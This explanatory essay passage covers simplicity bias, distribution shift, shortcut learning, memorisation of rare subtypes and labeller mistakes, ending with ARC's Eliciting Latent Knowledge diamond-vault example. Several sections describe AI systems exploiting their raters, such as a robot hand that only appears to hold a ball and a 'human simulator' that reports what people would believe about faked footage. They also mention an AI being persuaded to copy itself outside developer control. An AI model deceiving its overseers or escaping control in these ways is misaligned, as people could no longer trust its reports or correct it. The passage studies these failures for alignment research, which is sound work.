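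A change in how often each input occurs need not mislead the learner if the inputs include everything that bears on the label and the models available to the learner include the true relation between inputs and label. Hand considers it risky to claim that both conditions hold.

### A limit on total errors

The best theoretical argument for simplicity under distribution shift comes from Solomonoff's work on prediction. It concerns a learner that labels inputs one at a time and is told the correct label after each guess.

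The learner starts with the same weights as the Occam bound, 2^(−K(c)) for each classifier c, which add up to at most 1. For each input, the classifiers vote in proportion to their weights. When the correct label arrives, the learner discards every classifier that got it wrong. Each time the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears, so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) is left. But the learner never discards the target, whose weight is 2^(−K(target)). It follows that

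total number of mistakes ≤ K(target)

The Python condition for "even" takes 56 bits, including its line break. A weighted vote of all Python conditions would therefore make at most 56 mistakes about evenness on any sequence of whole numbers. The proof doesn't depend on how probable each input is, so the limit would still be 56 if someone trained the learner on numbers up to 100 and then switched to numbers in the billions, or chose each number to be as misleading as possible.

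For labels that are partly random, Solomonoff's theorem limits the total squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true ones. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) notes that the theorem also applies to classification. The theorem's main assumption is that some program generates the labels or their probabilities, an assumption that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls very weak. If the relation between inputs and labels changes over time, as it may for bank customers, the program has to describe the change, which makes the program longer and raises the limit on the error.

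The limit on mistakes applies only to the weighted vote. A learner that always follows the shortest classifier that still fits can do much worse, because each mistake may eliminate only that classifier. Chernov and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as exponentially worse. With a 20-bit target, the vote makes at most 20 mistakes, while the learner that follows one classifier could make about a million. This matters for the heuristic because people usually apply it to one classifier at a time.

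Solomonoff's learner can't run on a real computer because it has to consider every program. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves a similar bound for a learner whose programs have a fixed length and limited time and memory. The learner's total loss is at most the loss of any program in the set plus the length of that program's shortest version. All the programs have equal weight, but simple ones still have an advantage because the set contains more copies of them. For example, a 20-bit program can be padded to 100 bits with 2⁸⁰ different endings that do nothing, so its copies make up one part in 2²⁰ of all 100-bit programs.

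He then extends the argument to neural networks. The learner starts by assigning equal probability to every setting of the weights within some region and updates those probabilities after each label. The many settings that compute nearly the same function correspond to the padded copies. Suppose the settings that closely match a good network make up one part in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the region. Over any sequence of inputs, the learner's total loss then exceeds that network's by at most 5,000 bits, plus a small tolerance for each input. Over a million inputs, the 5,000 bits average 0.005 bits per input.

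Dropping the assumption about inputs loosens the bound. Ordinary theory requires the settings to match the good network only on average over the training source, while Bushnaq requires them to match it on every input that might occur. Fewer settings meet this requirement, so the description is longer. A user who can rule out some inputs, such as pictures above a certain brightness, may get a tighter bound.

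The result is about an ideal form of learning, and it is not yet clear how close trained networks come to it. Bushnaq asks whether starting from random network weights is roughly equivalent to starting from random programs. He thinks this is false for many designs, and even for transformers, the design behind current language models, a proof turned out to be harder than he expected. The proof of the ideal result also requires the learner to update after every label, but developers often stop adjusting a network once they put it into use. A network that has settled on the reversing rule by then can be wrong about every number above 100 forever.

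### The odds against an arbitrary exception

Under the same weights, a preference for simplicity counts strongly against an arbitrary exception. Suppose that, in some compact language, adding an exception for one number to the rule "even" takes 15 more bits, with 5 to indicate an exception and 10 to specify which number from 1 to 1,024 it is. The longer rule then starts with 2⁻¹⁵ times the weight of "even", or odds of about 1 to 33,000. Examples on which the two rules agree leave these odds unchanged. If 26 never occurs in training, the odds that it is an exception are still about 1 to 33,000 when a user asks about it.

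There are 1,024 rules of this kind, and together they have one thirty-second of the weight of "even". An exception somewhere is therefore not very improbable, but an exception at the particular number in question is very improbable. If the target has an exception, the learner makes a single mistake there and then corrects itself.

A change that begins beyond the training data is more likely to cause errors. Suppose another 15-bit addition reverses every label above some number t, where t can be anything from 1 to 1,024. Training on all the numbers up to 100 eliminates the rules with t below 100 and leaves 925. Fifty of those label 150 differently from "even", so the odds of a reversed label there are about 1 to 650. All 925 label 2,000 differently, so the odds there are about 1 to 35. The learner should therefore be less confident about inputs further from the examples, although "even" is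 equally simple for every input.

### When the errors occur

Solomonoff's bound limits the total number of errors but not their timing. Chernov and colleagues say that because his predictor is universal, nothing useful can be said about its accuracy at a particular moment. Suppose a target takes 500 bits to describe, and the predictor has made 450 mistakes on a million ordinary inputs. At most 50 mistakes remain. They may be spread over the next billion inputs, or they may fall on the first 50 unusual ones, in which case a user who cares about exactly those inputs gets only wrong answers.

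The bound can tighten as data arrive. Chernov and colleagues show that, after the learner has seen a sequence x, its remaining loss is at most about K(target | x) plus the number of bits needed to describe the length of x. In one of their examples, every observation is the same 512 by 512 picture of randomly coloured dots. The picture takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original bound allows millions of errors. After the first observation, the new bound allows only a small constant number of errors.

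A low K(target | x) doesn't guarantee that the next prediction will be good. Chernov and colleagues prove this with a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever. After l zeros, the data and a very short instruction, "switch to ones now", are enough to work out the target. But the data contain no sign that a switch is due, and the predictor assigns a probability of at most roughly 2^(−K(l)) to the next symbol being 1. If l is a typical number near a million, it takes about 20 bits to describe, so the predictor assigns the switch a probability of roughly one in a million.

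Even the limit on total error may not hold for learners that only approximate the ideal predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, preprint, October 2026) studies predictors whose average loss over all possible sources exceeds the ideal by at most a small amount η. The extra error, averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weights, is also at most about η. But for a single source with prior weight w, it can be as large as about η/w, and w shrinks exponentially as the source becomes more complex.

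Li and Teng's proof uses a predictor that is ideal except after one rare opening sequence, where it guesses as if by coin toss for a while. If the opening has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and η is 0.01 bits, the predictor can guess about 10,500 times without exceeding its allowance. On a source that always begins with that opening, its total squared error is about 5,200, while the ideal predictor's would be at most about 14 if the source also has a weight of 2⁻²⁰. Li and Teng suggest this may help explain why models with excellent average benchmark scores can fail badly in rare situations. Their theorem shows that such failures are possible but does not show that trained models usually have them.

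### Shortcuts

A preference for simplicity works against arbitrary exceptions, because they take extra bits to describe, but it doesn't protect against an unintended rule that is as short as the intended one. Suppose that in every training picture the birds labelled "water bird" appear in front of water. A rule about the background and a rule about the bird's shape both fit. If the background rule takes 30 bits and the shape rule takes 40, the background rule starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour, and more pictures of the same kind won't change those odds. Which rule is shorter depends on the language the learner uses to describe them. Texture or colour may be easier for a network to compute than shape, even if shape is the obvious feature to a person.

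In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term "shortcut learning" for a network's reliance on rules that work on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions. A well-known case from 2022 involves CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent could earn full reward either by going right or by going to the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end.

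Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly networks prefer simpler cues. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two labels with it. In one dataset, each input had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to label every input correctly. One coordinate separated the labels with a single cut. On each of the others, the labels alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

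To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers scrambled a cue by replacing its value in each input with the value from another input chosen at random. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but scrambling all 49 complex coordinates made essentially no difference. The networks had not used the complex coordinates, even though these were also good cues.

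The same thing happened with pictures. Each training picture showed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. The networks relied only on the digit. They were still very confident when the digit and the photograph indicated different labels, so their confidence did not reveal the conflict.

Shah and colleagues then changed the simple cue so that it could predict the right label at most 95% of the time, while the complex cues remained perfect. In these artificial datasets, the networks still relied only on the simple cue, which increased their error even on inputs from the same source as the training data. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) solved the problem.

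These were small, artificial problems from 2020, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is common elsewhere. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers chose such datasets because the separate cues are easier to define in them. Their paper uses a more general definition of a cue and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

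A weaker preference for simplicity is sometimes better. In 2025 Damien Teney and colleagues searched for new activation functions, the formulas that a network's units apply to their inputs. They found functions that favoured more complex classifiers and gave better results on tabular data and in some cases of shortcut learning. For images, the best functions they found were almost the same as the standard ones.

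### How the amount of data changes the preferred cue

More training data can lead a learner to drop a shortcut, if the shortcut sometimes fails on that data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the learner as minimising the same total that Achille and colleagues used, the length of the classifier plus the bits needed to record the labels given the classifier. Only the second part grows with the number of examples, so with enough examples a longer but more accurate classifier gives a smaller total.

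The table applies this to three imaginary classifiers of handwritten digits. The first uses only the colour of the digit, takes 20 bits and is wrong on 20% of the training source. The second uses the shape, takes 1,000 bits and is wrong on 5%. The third combines the shape with watermarks that reveal where each picture came from. It takes 10,000 bits and is wrong on 1%.

| Cues used | Total bits, 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
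|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | **742** | 7,239 | 72,213 |
| Shape | 1,286 | **3,864** | 29,640 |
| Shape and watermark | 10,081 | 10,808 | **18,079** |

The learner switches from colour to shape at about 2,250 examples, and from shape to the combination at about 44,000. If pictures from a new source have different colours and watermarks, only the shape rule will keep its accuracy. So the learner does well on the new pictures if it has between about 2,250 and 44,000 training examples, and badly if it has fewer or more.

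This complicates the heuristic, because the simplest classifier fails on new pictures when there are fewer than 2,250 training examples, while the most complex one fails when there are more than 44,000. A stronger preference for simplicity would have prevented the second failure. The combined classifier would also pass a test on data from the training source, where it is the most accurate of the three. At 100,000 examples, its description is only 0.1 bits per example, so the ratio of complexity to data gives little reason to distrust it.

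Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified coloured and watermarked digits as above or below 5. They controlled how reliable each cue was and made the watermarks more complex by using more patterns. They report that the networks switched cues in the same order as an ideal compressor. Shah and colleagues' networks seem less flexible, since they kept using a simple cue even though the other cues were more accurate. The datasets in that study may have been too small to justify a more complex classifier, or the networks' bias towards simplicity may have been stronger than efficient compression requires.

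### Broader training data

An obvious remedy for a shortcut is to add training examples in which it gives the wrong label. If the learner must fit the training data perfectly, one picture of a water bird on land rules out the background rule. A learner that allows for noise needs more such examples. Suppose the background is misleading in 0.1% of 10,000 pictures. Recording those exceptions takes about 114 bits, so the learner will keep the background rule if the shape rule is more than 114 bits longer. If the background is misleading in 1% of the pictures, recording the exceptions takes about 808 bits, and the learner will switch to the shape rule as long as it is less than 808 bits longer.

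Li and Teng prove a related result for approximate predictors. If a rare family of tasks makes up 0.1% of the training data, and training again gets within η = 0.01 bits of the ideal, their formula limits the extra total squared error on that family to about 28. Raising the family's share to 10% lowers the limit to about 3.2, while the limit for the original mixture of tasks rises only from 0.01 to 0.17. The calculation assumes that training comes equally close to the ideal on the new mixture.

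Broadening the training data helps only if someone has thought of the right way to do it. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on training AI systems to act as their developers intend, illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. If it has seen forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between familiar cases. A fork with two or six lies just outside them, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further away. The essay recommends deciding how the system should label examples near the edges of the category, then adding them to the training data. It also recommends varying details that shouldn't matter, such as lighting and background. In a 2016 study it cites, varying the textures, lighting and furniture in simulated rooms helped a system trained only in simulation fly through real rooms.

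The essay proposes doing the same for rare but serious decisions. For instance, an AI system could practise on cases where a user argues persuasively that it should copy itself outside its developer's control. The essay acknowledges that little research has tested this directly, that the size of the benefit is unclear, and that such training could backfire if it conflicts with the rest of what the system has learned.

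### Classifiers that flag unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to make the classifier more cautious where the training examples give little guidance. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes choosing a simple rule that also classifies as few inputs as possible as positive. In its example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 are positive and 4, 14 and 28 are negative. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is slightly longer and much narrower. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it repeats the positive examples, so it can never accept a new case.

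A conservative learner therefore accepts some extra complexity to get fewer false positives. The plain heuristic would instead favour "all odd numbers". If the target really is oddness, the narrower rule wrongly rejects 21. The conservative choice is better only where a false positive does more harm than a false negative.

Arbital's main illustration is a powerful AI system that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may not exclude poison. Showing the system a burrito with botulinum toxin might teach it to avoid that poison but not ricin, so its developers would have to think of every danger in advance. A narrow rule based on the five good burritos could exclude poisons nobody had listed, because none of the five contained any. The rule would have to describe the burritos themselves, since a poisoned burrito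 can look exactly like a safe one in a picture.

In a comment on this proposal, Christiano (2016) suggests that the system instead give probabilities to many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the object most likely to be a burrito. Yudkowsky replies that the two methods may give different results. If the examples contrast fresh burritos with stale ones, maximising the probability might produce something abnormally fresh. The system might even find a strange object whose appearance makes people certain that it is a burrito. Christiano's method could avoid the excessive freshness if one of its hypotheses were that a burrito can be too fresh, but Yudkowsky sees no guarantee of that. Christiano agrees that his approach depends on having good hypotheses, and says a narrow rule does too.

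A classifier can also pass doubtful cases to a person. One way to choose them is to flag any input for which more than a set share of the weighted vote disagrees with the majority. In the example with reversed labels, a limit of 1% would flag the input 2,000, where almost 3% of the weight disagrees, but not 150. The same limit would miss a bird whose background and shape conflict, because the shape rule has only about 0.1% of the weight. A limit of 0.05% would catch the bird but also flag 150 and many other inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

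A learner that avoids every mistake can end up declining to answer very often. Suppose it starts with 2²⁰ possible rules, one of which is correct, and declines whenever any two rules that fit the labels seen so far disagree. It will never make a mistake, but each correct label it receives after declining may eliminate only one rule, so it could decline about a million times. If it instead followed an equally weighted majority vote of the remaining rules, it would always answer and make at most 20 mistakes.

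Flagging also requires a measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Every new input differs from the training examples, if only in when it arrived, so someone has to choose which differences count. The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute, as Shah and colleagues found when they tested networks on inputs whose digit and photograph conflicted. A separate detector has to track features that the classifier ignores.

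Arbital presents conservatism as one safeguard among several. A system that searches hard for the best plan might find a dangerous case that still counts as normal, and people who check flagged cases can miss problems too. The proposal includes no experiments, so the case for it rests on its illustrative examples. Conservatism has a more modest use for ordinary classifiers. When a rule fits well, people can trust it near its training examples and check it elsewhere, without deciding whether it is simple enough to trust everywhere.

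## When the right boundary is complicated or the labels are wrong

A preference for simple classifiers can also hurt when new inputs come from the same source as the training data. The correct labelling may have so many special cases that no simple classifier handles them all. Or the people who labelled the examples may have made consistent mistakes, so a classifier that copies those mistakes fits the labels better than an accurate one.

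### Rare subtypes

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each category as a mixture of subtypes. Pictures of birds, for example, vary by species, viewpoint and background. Many collections of pictures and text have a "long tail" of rare subtypes that together make up a large share of the data. Feldman assumes that a learner often can't label a subtype reliably without at least one training example of it.

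He says a learner has memorised an example's label if it is much more likely to label that example correctly after training on the full training set than after training on the same set without the example.

A scaled-down version of one of his cases shows why memorising can help. Suppose we have 1,000 training pictures and two possible labels. A 20-bit rule correctly labels the common subtypes, which make up 80% of the source. Another 10% consists of 100 uncommon subtypes, each with a frequency of one in 1,000. The last 10% consists of 100,000 very rare subtypes, each with a frequency of one in a million. Half of the uncommon and very rare subtypes are pluses, and knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the label of another.

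On average, 37 of the 100 uncommon subtypes are missing from the training set, 37 appear once and 26 appear more than once. About 100 of the very rare subtypes also appear once. A classifier can label the whole tail minus by default and list the subtypes that turned out to be pluses, using about 17 bits for each one listed. The table compares three such classifiers, using the Occam ceilings at δ = 0.05.

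| Pluses on the list | Description | Training error | Ceiling on error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 bits | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Subtypes with two or more examples | 245 bits | 6.8% | 36% | 8.7% |
| All subtypes in the training set | 1,406 bits | 0% | 98% | 6.8% |

The ceilings rank the classifiers in exactly the wrong order. The longest classifier has the largest generalisation gap, 6.8 points, but makes the fewest errors on new pictures.

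Most of the learner's list barely lowers the error. About 68 of the listed pluses rest on a single example, and 50 of those are very rare subtypes that together lower the error by only 0.005 points. The other 18 are uncommon subtypes that together lower it by 1.8 points. Each of these subtypes appeared exactly once, so the learner cannot tell the two groups apart and has to memorise all 68 to get the benefit of the 18. A bound that holds for every distribution must cover the case where all 68 are useless, which is why Feldman thinks such bounds are a bad guide here.

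Memorising is worthwhile only if the tail contains subtypes with a frequency of roughly one in n. If the whole tail consisted of very rare subtypes, the full list would lower the error by about 0.01 points. The classifier must also give the memorised label to other members of the subtype. The lookup table of ten-bit strings did not do this, because each entry affected only one string.

Feldman also calculates the increase in error for a more realistic tail, in which the second most common subtype is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. If there are ten equally common labels, the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, and one that guesses on those single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

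The argument extends to labels with some random errors. If 10% of labels are wrong, the label on a single example is still probably right, so memorising it still helps, though the gain is a fifth smaller. The learner will also memorise some wrong labels. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. But when a subtype has many examples, the learner can follow the majority and ignore the mistakes.

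### Measurements on pictures

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three image datasets. Retraining with and without each image would have taken millions of runs, so they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The highest-scoring pictures were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

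Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a memorised training picture and a test picture in which training on the first raised the chance of labelling the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 774 of the 888, only one training picture had an effect that large. When they retrained networks without the training pictures in these pairs, which were at most about 2% of the training set, accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the 888 pictures accounted for nearly all of the drop. MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary much less, had only 35 such pairs.

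Some of this effect comes from how people collected the pictures. When a training picture raised the chance by more than 40 points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or part of one series of photographs. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different series.

Someone who examines only part of a network can easily miss memorisation. Feldman and Zhang also retrained only the last layer of a trained network. Just 38 CIFAR-100 pictures then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already memorised the rest, so measuring the last layer's complexity given those layers would miss almost all of the memorisation.

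Limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy. Differential privacy is a training method that restricts how much any single example can affect the result. In 2017 experiments by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, which Feldman cites, it reduced accuracy on pictures of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Feldman attributes such losses to the tail of rare examples. He and Zhang expect that compressing a network could likewise do the most harm to groups with few examples. A user who picks the smaller of two networks may therefore get worse results for those groups.

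These measurements were made in 2020 on networks of that time. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports the first test of the theory on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts work on language as further support. It also warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that some of the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised examples also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

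### Categories such as "good"

Some categories have complicated boundaries because they depend on what people value. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky objected that no such training set settles whether a microscopic, molecular smiley face counts as a smile, because a classifier that accepts it and one that rejects it can both fit every example of smiles, frowns, cats and boats. People reject the molecular face at once because they know what they want the machine to do. For a different purpose, such as sorting artworks, someone might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

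The molecular face would be distribution shift, but Yudkowsky's argument is broader. Labels contain information only about the considerations that affected them. For instance, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody in the pictures was on life support.

The same gap can occur when training inputs and new inputs come from the same source. A consideration that decides one case in 10,000 has a 37% chance of affecting none of 10,000 training labels. If 500 such considerations matter, about 184 will affect no training label, and those 184 will decide about 1.8% of new cases.

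A category can be complicated and still be easy to check. A companion essay, *Unnatural Categories*, gives the example of poison. Substances act on the body in many complex ways, but a simple experiment can show whether a given one is poisonous. There is no comparable experiment for "good". Yudkowsky expects people would need full moral arguments to decide many borderline cases, most of which they haven't yet imagined.

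Later readers have objected that neural networks did learn complicated categories from examples. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of training a network to play chess by showing it winning and losing games, but strong chess programs now use trained networks. One reader asked a language model about molecular smiley faces and got the answer that people would want. Like Zack Davis in the dispute about advanced AI, these critics object to arguing from the number of classifiers that fit the data.

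Defenders reply that the essay concerns the category a machine acts on. They say a model trained to give answers that people rate highly would reject the molecular smile regardless of what governed the rest of its behaviour. The critics respond that a model can't predict those ratings without learning much of what people care about.

The critics are right that examples can teach complicated categories. A model that has already learned a lot about people from text may need only a short addition to pick out "smile", so the category's conditional complexity can be low even if its full description is very long. Chess is a poor guide to "good", though, because the rules determine who won and a program can generate as many correct labels as it needs. Human writing cannot supply an agreed answer to a question people have not considered or still dispute.

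An observer can check part of this by testing a classifier separately on rare subtypes. In the example with 1,000 pictures, the two longer classifiers differ on only about 18 of 1,000 random test pictures, but they differ on about half of the pictures from uncommon subtypes that appeared once in training. The test requires excluding near-duplicates of training pictures, sorting the test pictures by subtype, and counting the training examples of each subtype. High accuracy on subtypes with a single training example suggests that memorising helped. Low accuracy on subtypes with no training examples is a reason to collect more data, and a simpler classifier would not fix it.

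### Regular mistakes by the labeller

Random mistakes in labels often do little damage. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from a training set with twenty random labels for every reliable one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any particular wrong one.

Regular mistakes are more harmful than random ones because a short rule can describe them. Suppose a labeller marks even numbers plus but wrongly believes that numbers ending in 0 are not even. The target rule is `x%2==0`, which has six characters. The labeller's answers follow `x%2==0<x%10`, which has eleven and requires the number to be even and its last digit to be above 0. The target is 40 bits shorter, but it disagrees with a tenth of the labels, and recording those exceptions takes about 0.47 bits per example. From about 86 examples onwards, a learner that minimises the combined length of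 the rule and its exceptions will choose the labeller's rule, whose advantage grows with more examples. If the same share of mistakes had been random, no short rule could have predicted them, and the learner would have kept `x%2==0`.

The Occam bound and the held-out test still work, but they measure disagreement with the labeller. On fresh numbers from the same labeller, the labeller's rule appears to make no errors and "even" appears to be wrong 10% of the time, but the true error rates are the reverse.

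### Predicting a person or describing the world

In a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, Paul Christiano contrasted two systems for labelling videos. One predicts what label a person would give. The other connects videos with descriptions in roughly the way a human brain does. The two usually agree, but they can differ on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. If a person would accept the offer, the first system answers "apple" and the second does not.

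Christiano suggested that searching for simple programs would tend to find the system that predicts people, while searching for small circuits would tend to find the other system. A short program can run for a very long time, so it could work out a person's behaviour from general principles. A circuit needs separate parts for each step of a calculation, so a small circuit cannot do that much computation.

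Learning from human judgements has already produced errors of this kind. In a 2017 experiment that Dario Amodei and colleagues described, people judged a simulated robot hand from video. The system learned to put the hand between the camera and a ball, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the ball.

People disagree about how serious this problem is for language models. Some expect more capable models to exploit their raters' mistakes more often, because those mistakes are regular and easy to predict. Others point out that these models learn mostly by predicting text and later training on ratings changes them only a little. On this view, the result depends on details of training, so theory alone can't settle it.

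### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety group Alignment Research Center (ARC), develops the same contrast. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out the effects of a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases they understand.

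The reporter is meant to be a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which uses only the plan and the footage to predict what a person would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and fakes the camera footage, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

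When all the training labels are correct, both reporters fit perfectly. Any labelling mistake favours the simulator, which reproduces the mistake. Suppose footage fooled the labellers in 50 of 10,000 training cases. Recording those exceptions takes about 454 bits, so an ideal compressor would select the translator only if it were more than 454 bits shorter than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since training might produce the simulator even without them.

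### What a complexity penalty favours

Whether a complexity penalty favours the translator or the simulator depends on the predictor. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, which stays the same length whatever the predictor. The translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's calculations. If the predictor represents objects, the rule for "the diamond is in the room" may be short. If it represents only atoms, or uses concepts that no person would recognise, the rule could be very long. So with a complicated enough predictor, the penalty favours the simulator.

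The comparison also changes when the reporter can use parts of the predictor without adding their bits to its own total. The figures in the following table are imaginary, and both reporters receive the plan and the footage as input. Knowledge of how the world works takes 1,000,000 bits, a model of human reasoning takes 300,000, and the translation rules take 20,000. If the predictor already contains a model of human reasoning, an instruction to use it takes 5,000 bits.

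| Reporter | Bits from scratch | Given a predictor without a model of people | Given a predictor with a model of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,020,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Human simulator | 300,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 |

Written from scratch, the simulator is shorter than the translator because it has to encode only how people reason. If the predictor already supplies knowledge of the world but no model of people, the translator is shorter. If the predictor supplies both, the simulator is shorter again. A predictor trained on large amounts of human writing probably contains some model of what people believe, so measuring complexity conditional on the predictor could make the problem worse.

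A penalty on computing time may help the translator more, because it can reuse the predictor's calculations. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising but not sufficient, because finding the answer in a very large predictor could be slow, and the training cases might require only quick human reasoning.

ARC's *ELK prize results* covers another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could get this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage.

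All these arguments are thought experiments about simplified predictors. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that a complexity penalty gives no guarantee, but they don't show how often training would produce a human simulator.

### Relabelling by a more careful source

An observer who suspects regular mistakes can ask a more careful source to relabel some cases, then check how the classifier labels those where the two sources differ. In the number example, the careful source would change about 100 labels out of 1,000, all for numbers ending in 0. A classifier that gives the original labels to those numbers has copied the labeller's mistake. The cases should come from outside the training set, because a classifier that memorises its training examples reproduces their random mistakes too.

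Random samples are inefficient when mistakes are rare. If the original labeller is wrong 0.5% of the time, relabelling 1,000 random cases will uncover only about five mistakes. Christiano and colleagues describe a way to produce difficult cases deliberately. One person operates the vault while trying to fool an observer, then labels the case. Suppose the operator exploits a weakness in the camera's software that the observer never considers. A reporter that merely predicts the observer's answer gets this case wrong, and the error can be detected because the operator knows what happened. If a reporter agrees with the operator on all 30 cases in a random sample of those that fooled the observer, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 10%.

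A reporter could still pass this test by simulating a more careful person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would then miss tampering that depends on physics nobody knows, which no human could label correctly. An observer can also look for inconsistent answers about two nearly identical plans where the camera reveals the tampering in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only where a person could see it, it is probably simulating people. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that a simulator could also learn to keep its answers consistent, and that in some cases this would take less computation than direct translation.
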